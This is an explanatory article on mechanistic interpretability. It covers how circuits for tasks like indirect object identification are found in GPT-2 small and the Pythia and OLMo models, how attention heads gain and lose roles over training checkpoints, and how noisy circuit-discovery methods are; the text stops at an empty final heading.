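# Stable algorithms, changing heads: how a language model's circuits persist through training

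## Attention heads, circuits and training checkpoints

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its parts compute. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a particular task. Most studies look for a circuit only in a model that has finished training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at many points during training, so they could ask whether a circuit keeps the same components over time and whether it keeps the same method.

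### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers, several hundred long in a small model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Researchers write a head as (layer, head) and count from zero, so (9,6) is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

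Heads and MLPs add to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it, so a head in layer 9 can use something that a head in layer 3 added.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At position *i*, a head computes

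$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix, learned in training, that fixes what the head carries across. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position *j*, and the weights add up to one. To set them, the head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from every position up to and including it. Where a head reads and what it copies are therefore separate matters, and a head in an earlier layer can change the first without touching the second, by writing something into the residual stream that alters the query.

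After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because every component only ever added to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum:

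$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum \text{heads} + \sum \text{MLPs}\Big)W_U$$

Here $x$ is the vector the final token started with. A researcher can use the sum to estimate how much head (9,9) by itself adds to the logit for "Mary". GPT-2 rescales the total just before the last multiplication, so the individual shares are not exactly to scale.

### The indirect object task

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the task indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects, and used both orders of the two names in the opening clause. A three-step procedure solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice,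 and output the one that is left.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to *e* raised to the difference of their logits, so "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John" in a sentence with that score. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. The gap probably comes from the scoring, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank another word above both. The logit difference ignores other words and measures only the choice between the names, which is what the circuit is supposed to explain.

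### Ablation and path patching

Researchers test whether the model depends on a component by replacing the component's output and measuring the change in the logit difference. This is called ablation, and there are three common choices of replacement.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suspected that 0 is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the output having its usual average size. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over a set of reference sentences. The choice of reference set matters. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Averaging over these keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes the information about which name occurred twice. If they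 had averaged over the task's own sentences, the information that some name repeats would have survived the ablation, because every one of those sentences repeats a name.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. For that other input, Tigges and colleagues used "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The inserted value is one the model does produce, but it points to the wrong name for the original prompt, so this test is harsher than removing the information. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, a circuit's score depends on the kind of ablation used, and the choice can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

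Plain ablation has a further limit. If ablating head (8,6) lowers the logit difference, the head may have acted on the logits directly, or it may have influenced some later head that did. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell these apart. It measures the effect of one component (the sender) on another (the receiver) along a chosen route, in five steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one with three random names, and store the output of every head in both runs.
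2. Fix every head at its output on the original sentence, except the sender, which gets its output on the altered sentence.
3. Run the model on the original sentence with those values in place, and let the MLPs recompute.
4. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
5. Run the model on the original sentence again, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

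Because step 2 keeps the other heads fixed, the change in the sender can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. If the logit difference then drops sharply, the model uses that route. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later extended the method to any number of paths at once, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

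With these tools, a researcher can check a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the model still does the task. If it does, the circuit is faithful. In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree, so researchers set a threshold. Tigges and colleagues accepted the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

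Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits, finding first the heads that affect the output, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven roles according to what each head does within the algorithm. The table gives the heads for each role and, for the John and Mary sentence, the position at which they act and the position they mainly attend to.

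| Role | Heads | Acts at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | (2,2), (4,11) | "and" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | (0,1), (0,10), (3,0) | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | (5,5), (5,8), (5,9), (6,9) | second "John" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | (7,3), (7,9), (8,6), (8,10) | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | (9,6), (9,9), (10,0) | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | (10,7), (11,10) | final "to" | "Mary" |
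| Backup name-mover | (9,0), (9,7), (10,1), (10,2), (10,6), (10,10), (11,2), (11,9) | final "to" | varies |

The model first detects in two ways that "John" has occurred before. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and record that the token is a repeat. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which have already recorded at "and" that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match on that record. In other settings, induction heads continue patterns by raising the logit of B after A B … A. Here, both they and the duplicate-token heads mostly pass on the location of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched in the output of both groups from sentences with the positions changed, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with different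 names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information at the end of the sentence and write it into the residual stream, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". Their output mixes two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were inverted. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name signal inverted, to −0.99 with the position signal inverted, and to −3.16 with both inverted. In that last case, the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had originally preferred "Mary". The position signal matters a little over twice as much as the name signal.

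Last, name-mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and copy it into the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a single name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest logits. The rate was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for an average head. This "copy score" is a role score, a measure of how strongly a head shows the behaviour that defines a role. Researchers can compute it for any head in any model without first finding a circuit. Backup name-movers copy little unless researchers ablate the regular ones.

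With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. The account also correctly predicts that the model will make more errors when both names are repeated. With "Mary had a good day." inserted between the two clauses, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an inserted sentence about John did not raise the error rate.

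The circuit did less well on a stricter test. If it contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both equally. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that break this rule and found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original score of 3.56. They could not interpret these sets, which mixed heads from several roles. They also did not investigate the MLPs, although the model fails the task when they ablate all the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit is therefore a well-supported but incomplete account of how the model moves the names.

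### Copy suppression

The negative name-mover heads look odd because they attend to "Mary" and then lower that name's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging might protect the model from large penalties when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general explanation by studying head (10,7) on ordinary web text. Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head (10,7) attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they ablated everything the head does except suppress tokens the model was already predicting, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

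Copy-suppression heads behave the same way in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, but on the indirect object task they hurt performance in GPT-2 small and help it in Pythia. In GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads have already raised the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", by the time the copy-suppression heads act, so the copy-suppression heads lower it. Tigges and colleagues found that in the Pythia models both names already have high logits at that point, and the copy-suppression heads lower the one that has appeared more often, which is "John".

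### The Pythia models

GPT-2 small is available only in its finished form. To follow a circuit through training, researchers need checkpoints, copies of a model's parameters saved along the way. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a family of models for this purpose. They had found that researchers could say little about how language models develop during training, partly because no public family had both enough checkpoints and a known order of training data. OPT, a comparable family, offered two checkpoints per model, and GPT-Neo offered 30.

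Pythia is a suite of language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on a large collection of English text called the Pile and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version of the text saw it in the same order. Training took 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, roughly 300 billion tokens in total. Biderman and colleagues saved each model before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The checkpoints are therefore very close together at the start, but later ones are about 2 billion tokens apart and would not show a head that changed and changed back between them.

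Pythia-160m, one of the smaller models, has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues analyzed its circuit for the indirect object task at the end of training and found most of the same roles as in GPT-2 small: induction heads, S-inhibition heads, name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads, but no duplicate-token heads. They then examined earlier checkpoints. Once the model had learned the task, its logit difference stayed broadly level for the rest of training, but a head with a high copy score at one checkpoint could lose it later while another head gained one. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm had stayed the same even though the heads changed. A table of head numbers like the one for GPT-2 small could therefore become outdated during training while the model still performed the task.

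## How heads lose and take over roles during training

A table of heads and roles can go out of date in two ways. In a replacement, one head stops filling a role and another takes it over. For example, head A might copy "Mary" to the output at one checkpoint, but by a later checkpoint head B copies names and A no longer does. In a rebalancing, the same heads keep the role but their shares of the effect change. For example, A might supply 80% of the name-moving effect early in training and 30% later, with B supplying the rest both times.

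A head can also enter or leave a circuit without taking over or losing a role. Researchers who compare many checkpoints find circuits with an automatic method that scores the importance of every connection in the model and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If a head's connections score just above the cutoff at one checkpoint and just below it at the next, the head drops out of the circuit even though it does almost exactly what it did before. To show that a head has lost its role, researchers have to measure what it does.

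### Role scores

Tigges and colleagues measured this with role scores, most of which came from earlier studies of a single type of head.

The copy score is the one Wang and colleagues used for name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. It applies the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix, then the unembedding, to the name's vector after the first MLP. It ignores where the head attends.

The succession score applies the same idea to things that come in order. A successor head raises the logit of "Friday" when it attends to "Thursday", or of "12" when it attends to "11". Tigges and colleagues calculated

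$$M = \text{MLP}_0(W_E)\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

where $W_E$ is the matrix that gives each token its starting vector and $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP. The entry in row *x* and column *y* is the amount by which the head would raise the logit of *y* on attending to *x*. They took pairs of neighbours from lists of numbers, weekdays and months, and counted how often the true successor got a higher value than every other item in the lists.

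The induction score depends only on a head's attention weights. The test input is a segment of tokens followed by an exact repeat. If the segment is 50 tokens long, position 60 repeats the token at position 10. An induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11, which holds the token that came next the first time. The score is the head's average attention weight on such positions.

The copy-suppression score takes account of both attention and output. It comes from McDougall and colleagues' test of head (10,7), in which they ablated everything except copy suppression. They compared the model's predictions before and after with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is

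$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

where $D_{\text{partial}}$ is the divergence after this partial ablation and $D_{\text{full}}$ is the divergence after mean-ablating the whole head. If ablating the whole head shifts the predictions by 0.10 and the partial ablation shifts them by 0.02, copy suppression accounts for 80% of what the head does.

None of these scores measures how much a head matters to a task. A head could have a perfect copy score and contribute nothing to the indirect object task because it never attends to names. Tigges and colleagues therefore also used path patching to test whether the algorithm had stayed the same, as discussed in the next section. The copy and succession scores also count passes and failures, such as whether a name is among the top five logits, so they can fall suddenly when a slow drift in a head's parameters pushes many names out of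 the top five within a few checkpoints.

### Turnover in Pythia-160m

In most of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens, and successor heads appeared at around the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the indirect object task. Earlier studies found that components stayed constant once they had formed, but those studies followed models trained on at most 50 million tokens, and Pythia's training was about 6,000 times as long.

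Tigges and colleagues plotted up to five of the strongest heads for each role in Pythia-160m. Head (4,6) gained its name-moving behaviour after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. It kept the role for about 13 checkpoints, less than a tenth of the training run. Other heads took its place, and the model's performance on the task held up.

The clearest handover involves successor heads, which help with the Greater-Than task. In this task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Head (5,9) was the main successor head for most of training but lost its successor behaviour towards the end. Exactly then, head (11,0) showed more of this behaviour, and performance again stayed stable.

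The timing suggests that the two changes are probably connected, but the scores don't show that the two heads worked in the same way. Head (11,0) is in the last layer, so no later head can use its output, while head (5,9) is in the sixth of twelve layers, and heads in the six layers after it can use its output. It is also unclear whether (4,6) works like the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, which are in layers 9 and 10, after the S-inhibition heads that steer their attention away from the repeated name. A head in layer 4 could work that way only if the steering signal was ready much earlier, and its copy score doesn't measure that.

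Tigges and colleagues also added up each role's scores over all the heads in a model's circuit. The total for successor heads rose and then fell, but performance on Greater-Than did not fall. They suggest that fewer heads showed the behaviour but each had a larger effect on the logits. If the remaining heads had been successor heads all along, this would include some rebalancing. The total can't show whether this happened, because it adds up role scores, not effects on the output. It also counts only heads inside the circuit at that checkpoint, so a head that fell just below the cutoff would lower the total even if its behaviour had not changed.

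Tigges and colleagues thought that self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one, might help keep performance stable, but they did not test this.

### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits on four tasks in the six Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, at all 154 checkpoints, for a total of nearly 3,700 circuits. Wang and colleagues had found theirs by hand, and even an automated version of their approach needs at least one run of the model for every connection it tests. Tigges and colleagues therefore used a faster approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

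An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The aim is to estimate how much the model's performance would change if a single edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary, not John, gives the drink. The older method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the edge's two values by the gradient, which is the rate at which performance changes when the edge's value changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The estimate fails when the gradient is close to zero at the point where it is measured, because the edge then gets a low score even if it has a large effect.

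EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(e) = \big(a_e(x_1) - a_e(x_0)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}, \qquad x^k = x_0 + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_1 - x_0)$$

Here $x_1$ is the original prompt and $x_0$ is the corrupted one, both as lists of token vectors, and the points $x^k$ are blends of the two. Edge *e* carries the value $a_e$, and $M$ is the performance measure, such as the logit difference.

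Tigges and colleagues averaged each edge's score over the task's prompts and ranked the edges by absolute score. They then ran a binary search over circuit sizes, from one edge to 5% of all edges, to find the smallest circuit that met their 80% faithfulness threshold.

The 80% rule makes it likely that some heads will enter and leave the circuit. Suppose six heads can move names and the four strongest are enough to reach 80%, so the circuit may contain only those four. If the fifth-strongest head overtakes the fourth at the next checkpoint, it replaces that head in the circuit, although all six still move names. In a list of circuit members, this slight rebalancing looks the same as one head taking over another's role.

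### Overlap between checkpoints

To compare circuits from different checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

The overlap ranges from 0, for circuits with no heads in common, to 1, for identical circuits. If one circuit contains heads A, B, C and D and the next contains B, C, D and E, they share three heads out of five, so the overlap is 0.6. Changes in size also lower the overlap. A circuit that grows from four heads to eight and keeps the original four has an overlap of only 0.5 with its earlier version.

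Tigges and colleagues first compared each checkpoint's circuit with the circuits at all earlier checkpoints, and smoothed the results over time. Larger models had higher average overlap and fewer sharp drops, while the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models were the most volatile. Large changes could still come late in training, most clearly in the gendered-pronoun task, in which a model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he" and not "she".

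They then compared each circuit with the one at the end of training, without smoothing. The overlap rose over the run as a whole but went up and down throughout, which they took to mean that components were swapping in and out at every checkpoint. When they compared edges instead of components and weighted the comparison, the curve was much smoother. This suggests that much of the fluctuation came from components with little weight in the circuit.

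Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for the indirect object and subject–verb agreement tasks, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With only six models, a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence. Within a single model, circuit size sometimes stayed constant during training and sometimes fluctuated widely, and Tigges and colleagues found no pattern by model or task. They think the larger circuits have more heads doing the same job, without any head becoming more specialized.

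Circuit size may also explain part of the greater stability of larger models. Swapping one head in a circuit of four lowers the overlap to 0.6, but swapping one component in a circuit of 40 lowers it only to 0.95. Larger circuits would therefore look more stable even if the same number of heads changed roles in large and small models.

### Longer training runs in the OLMo models

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, also have public checkpoints, and their training runs are about ten times as long as Pythia's. OLMo-7B has 1,024 attention heads and was trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how it recalls facts. They wrote prompts for 160 facts of ten types, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", and examined the finished model and 40 checkpoints from the first 200,000 training steps.

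Hakimi and colleagues did not use EAP-IG. Their method, information flow routes, starts from a predicted token and works backwards, keeping each connection that contributes more than a set amount. It needs no corrupted prompt and no ablation. They assigned roles according to which tokens a head helps to produce:

- A general head contributes, on average, to more than 10% of all the tokens in the sentences.
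- An entity head passes the same 10% mark for the tokens of the subject and the answer.
- A relation-answer head passes it for the answers to one type of fact, such as capital cities.
- A fact-answer head passes it for the answer to a single fact.

A head that qualifies for several labels gets the broadest one.

The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 over training. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78 and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. Throughout training, the general heads overlapped strongly with those of the finished model. Fact-answer heads changed most, often moving from inactive to active and back. Heads in layers 10 to 18 were more stable than those in the early and late layers.

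At the last checkpoint before the finished model, the fact-answer heads had an overlap of only 0.2 with the final set. Two random sets of 99 heads out of 1,024 would overlap by about 0.05, so some of the heads persisted. This checkpoint comes from step 200,000 of about 652,000, although Hakimi and colleagues describe it as just before the final model. The overlap therefore shows how much changed over the last 1.9 trillion tokens, nearly 70% of training, and not how fast heads change from one checkpoint to the next.

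By step 200,000 the model could already answer most of the questions, having first reached 80% accuracy at step 25,000 for facts about places and at step 70,000 for facts about people. Much of the turnover therefore came after the model had learned the facts, as in Pythia-160m. Part of the turnover came from heads that took on new roles while keeping their old ones, which is not replacement in the sense defined above. Each head gets its broadest label, so a head that still helps to produce "Ottawa" but begins to contribute to many other tokens moves from the fact-answer group to the general one. Hakimi and colleagues found that specialized heads did tend to become more general.

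Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured something different in OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They asked whether the model uses the same components for different prompts of the same task at a single checkpoint. They ran EAP-IG on each of 500 prompts separately and kept the top 10% of components, or about 27 of the model's 272 heads and MLPs. The task circuit $S_P$ contains every component that appears in at least *P*% of these single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit $C_i$ that belongs to the task circuit:

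$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If nine of a typical prompt's 27 components belong to the task circuit, reuse is about 33%.

With *P* set to 95, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. On the indirect object task, it stayed between 19% and 26% for the rest of the main training run, or five to seven of 27 components. On arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, it fell below that range, but the model performed near chance on these tasks for most of training, so we can learn little from their circuits.

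The run ended with two shorter phases, each using about 51 billion tokens of curated data and a falling learning rate. After these, reuse on the indirect object task had dropped to 7%, or about two components. Li and Subramani also ablated a larger version of the task circuit, drawn from the top 30% of components for each prompt, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating a random set of the same size. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set did, by 50% to 70% of the model's original accuracy. After the final phases, the difference was 9% to 13%.

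Reuse compares prompts at one checkpoint, while the overlap that Tigges and colleagues found rising in Pythia compares checkpoints on a fixed task. Falling reuse therefore does not contradict their result or show that heads replaced one another over time. It does affect how far to trust circuits from late in training. If the model uses different components for different prompts, a circuit averaged over a sample of prompts depends more on which prompts are in the sample.

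### Noise in circuit discovery

Some of the turnover in circuits may come from the method that finds them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and describes how error enters at each stage. A component's exact importance varies a great deal from one prompt to another, even when the prompts come from the same generator. Methods such as EAP-IG approximate that importance and add errors of their own. A cutoff then determines which edges are included, so small differences in score can change the circuit. If two edges score 0.101 and 0.099 and the cutoff is 0.100, a slightly different set of prompts can drop the first edge and add the second.

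Méloux and colleagues tested whether repeated searches find the same circuit in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and searched for the circuit again on each one. They also paraphrased prompts, changed the corrupted inputs and varied the method's settings. The circuits they found were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Each model stayed the same throughout, so none of this variation came from training.

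Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ran a similar test that included Pythia-160m, the model in which Tigges and colleagues saw heads change roles. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the four circuits in pairs. They attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages. If $a^k$ is the value an edge carries at the *k*-th point between the two prompts and $g_k$ is the gradient there, EAP-IG calculates

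$$\frac{a^{m}-a^{0}}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} g_k$$

whereas their own method, CEAP, calculates

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} g_k\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\big)$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how much the edge's value changed at that step. Suppose the gradient is 10 at the first of two steps and 0 at the second, and the edge's value stays at 0 during the first step and rises to 1 during the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 5, although its value changed only at the step where changing it had no effect. CEAP gives it 0. In Wu and colleagues' tests, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

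Even with better scoring, circuits still varied with the wording of the prompts. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately, the circuits grouped by template. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap between their circuits. Circuits also differed by template in Pythia-160m on the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks. A circuit averaged over several templates may therefore combine several different circuits, and its components may depend on the mix of templates.

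The choice of method also affects which circuits are found. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, a related technique that calculates the gradient differently, in five fully trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Tigges and colleagues counted heads and MLPs together in Pythia, so if a few general-purpose MLPs were in nearly every circuit, they could keep the overlap between checkpoints high even while heads were changing. Noise would have the opposite effect and lower the overlap.

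Tigges and colleagues used only 70 prompts for the indirect object task and 200 for Greater-Than. They report that larger samples did not give significantly better results. But random error in an average over 70 prompts is nearly four times as large as in an average over 1,000, and Wu and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits still varied with 1,000 prompts. Tigges and colleagues appear to have used the same prompts at every checkpoint, which removes differences caused by drawing a new sample each time. However, an edge near the cutoff can still cross it after a tiny change in the model's parameters.

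The evidence that individual heads change is stronger than the evidence that circuit membership changes. The copy and succession scores are computed from the model's parameters and a fixed list of words, so sampling error in EAP-IG, which only affects which heads are scored, cannot make a head's score fall. Chance is also unlikely to explain why (11,0) strengthened just as (5,9) weakened. The gradual rise in whole circuits' overlap with the final circuit is probably real, since noise of a constant size would make the overlap fluctuate around a fixed level. The swaps between neighbouring checkpoints are much less certain. Researchers could test them by finding the circuit several times at a single checkpoint, using different samples of prompts, and checking whether those circuits overlap more than circuits from neighbouring checkpoints do. Tigges and colleagues report no such comparison, so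 the swaps could be small real changes in the circuit or errors in finding it.

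## How the algorithm was tested for sameness across checkpoints

Role scores can show that head (4,6) stopped copying names, but they can't show whether Pythia-160m then solved the task by another method. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task because it had the best-understood circuit of their four tasks. They worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160m by path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. They then defined three percentages, one for each step of the circuit, and calculated them at earlier checkpoints. The percentages depend on types of head, such as name-movers, rather than on particular heads, so they can be the same at two checkpoints whose circuits share no heads.

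The fully trained Pythia-160m uses the same steps as GPT-2 small, from induction heads to S-inhibition heads to name-movers. Copy-suppression heads also act on the output, but they don't use the signal from the S-inhibition heads.

### Sorting heads into types

Tigges and colleagues sorted the heads into types again at every checkpoint, without using the results from other checkpoints. A head had to affect the logit difference along the relevant route, and it had to behave like a head of its type. They started at the output and worked backwards:

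1. They patched each head's direct route to the logits. A head with a copy score above 10% counted as a name-mover or negative name-mover, and a head with a copy-suppression score above 10% counted as a copy-suppression head.
2. They patched each earlier head's route into the name-movers they had just found. To test whether a head was an S-inhibition head, they ablated the positional part of its signal (where the repeated name is) and kept the part that identifies the name. The head qualified if this lowered the logit difference through the name-movers, made them attend less to "Mary" and made them attend more to "John".
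3. They patched each earlier head's route into the S-inhibition heads. A head with an above-average induction score or duplicate-token score counted as an induction or duplicate-token head. Tigges and colleagues confirmed these by looking at the heads' attention patterns.

The duplicate-token score works like the induction score but measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy.

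The main text adds the condition that ablating the head must lower the logit difference. The appendix describes the procedure in more detail but omits this condition, and it includes negative name-movers, which work against the right answer in GPT-2 small. It is therefore unclear how Tigges and colleagues treated heads that lower the logit difference.

### The three ratios

For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected types:

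$$R = \frac{\sum_{h \in T} |e(h)|}{\sum_{h \in A} |e(h)|}$$

Here $e(h)$ is the change in the logit difference from patching head *h* along its route to the receiver, *A* is the set of all heads that can affect the receiver, and *T* is the set of heads in *A* that qualify as one of the expected types. The receiver is different for each ratio:

| Ratio | Receiver | Expected types | How a head qualifies |
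|---|---|---|---|
| Output ratio | Logits | Name-mover, negative name-mover, copy-suppression | Copy score or copy-suppression score above 10% |
| Name-mover ratio | Name-mover heads | S-inhibition | Passes all three conditions on the logit difference and attention |
| S-inhibition ratio | S-inhibition heads | Induction, duplicate-token | Above-average score for either type, confirmed by inspection |

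Suppose heads A and B are name-movers and head C is a copy-suppression head. If A loses its role between two checkpoints and B takes over A's share, the output ratio stays the same.

| Head | Effect at the earlier checkpoint | Effect at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A (name-mover) | 1.2 | 0 |
| B (name-mover) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| C (copy-suppression) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All unclassified heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
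| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Output ratio | 2.0 / 2.5 = 80% | 2.0 / 2.5 = 80% |

Suppose instead that head D takes over A's share. D has an effect of 1.2 but doesn't copy names or suppress tokens. The total is still 2.5, but only B and C count, so the ratio falls to 0.8 / 2.5, or 32%. The model's logit difference could be the same in both cases. Tigges and colleagues therefore argued that if unknown components took over part of the circuit, the ratio for that part would drop. The ratios stayed level, so they concluded the circuit was highly stable.

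The ratios use absolute values because heads can have opposite effects on the logit difference. If the name-movers add 2.0, other heads subtract 1.5 and the rest add 0.1, the net effect is 0.6. The name-movers would account for 333% of it, which is hard to interpret. With absolute values, the ratio always falls between 0 and 100%, but it doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the logit difference.

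The formula follows the appendix, which sums the absolute effects. The main text describes the denominator as the effect of ablating all the components that could influence the receiver. If that means ablating them together, the result could differ from the sum, because other heads may make up for the loss of one head but not of all of them.

### Results in five Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios for five Pythia models, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it doesn't learn the task, and the two largest models because of the cost. Once all the types of head had appeared in a model's circuit, they tested every later checkpoint for Pythia-160m and about a third of the later available checkpoints for the larger models.

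Once the circuit had formed, the ratios were stable and generally above 50%, with the output ratio above 70%. No ratio shifted sharply in any model when heads changed roles. Pythia-160m is the most informative case because Tigges and colleagues tested all its later checkpoints and had seen individual heads gain and lose roles in it. If head (4,6) had stopped moving names and heads of an unknown type had taken over, the output ratio should have dropped at around 30 billion tokens.

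The ratios were also high in the larger models. All five models had name-mover, copy-suppression and S-inhibition heads. The larger models also had duplicate-token heads, which Pythia-160m lacked, but Tigges and colleagues described this as a small difference between broadly similar models. They concluded that an analysis of a fully trained model may well apply to the same model at other points in training, and that researchers can sometimes learn about larger models by studying a small one.

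The researchers needed tasks simple enough for small models, and they thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer, would show different trends. All their models came from one family with the same architecture and training setup, so they could not tell whether the results would hold for other models. They ran the ratio test on only one of their four tasks, with 70 prompts. Random error from such a small sample could hide a small change in the ratios, but it can't explain why the ratios stayed level, because it would make them jump around.

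### Thresholds and baselines

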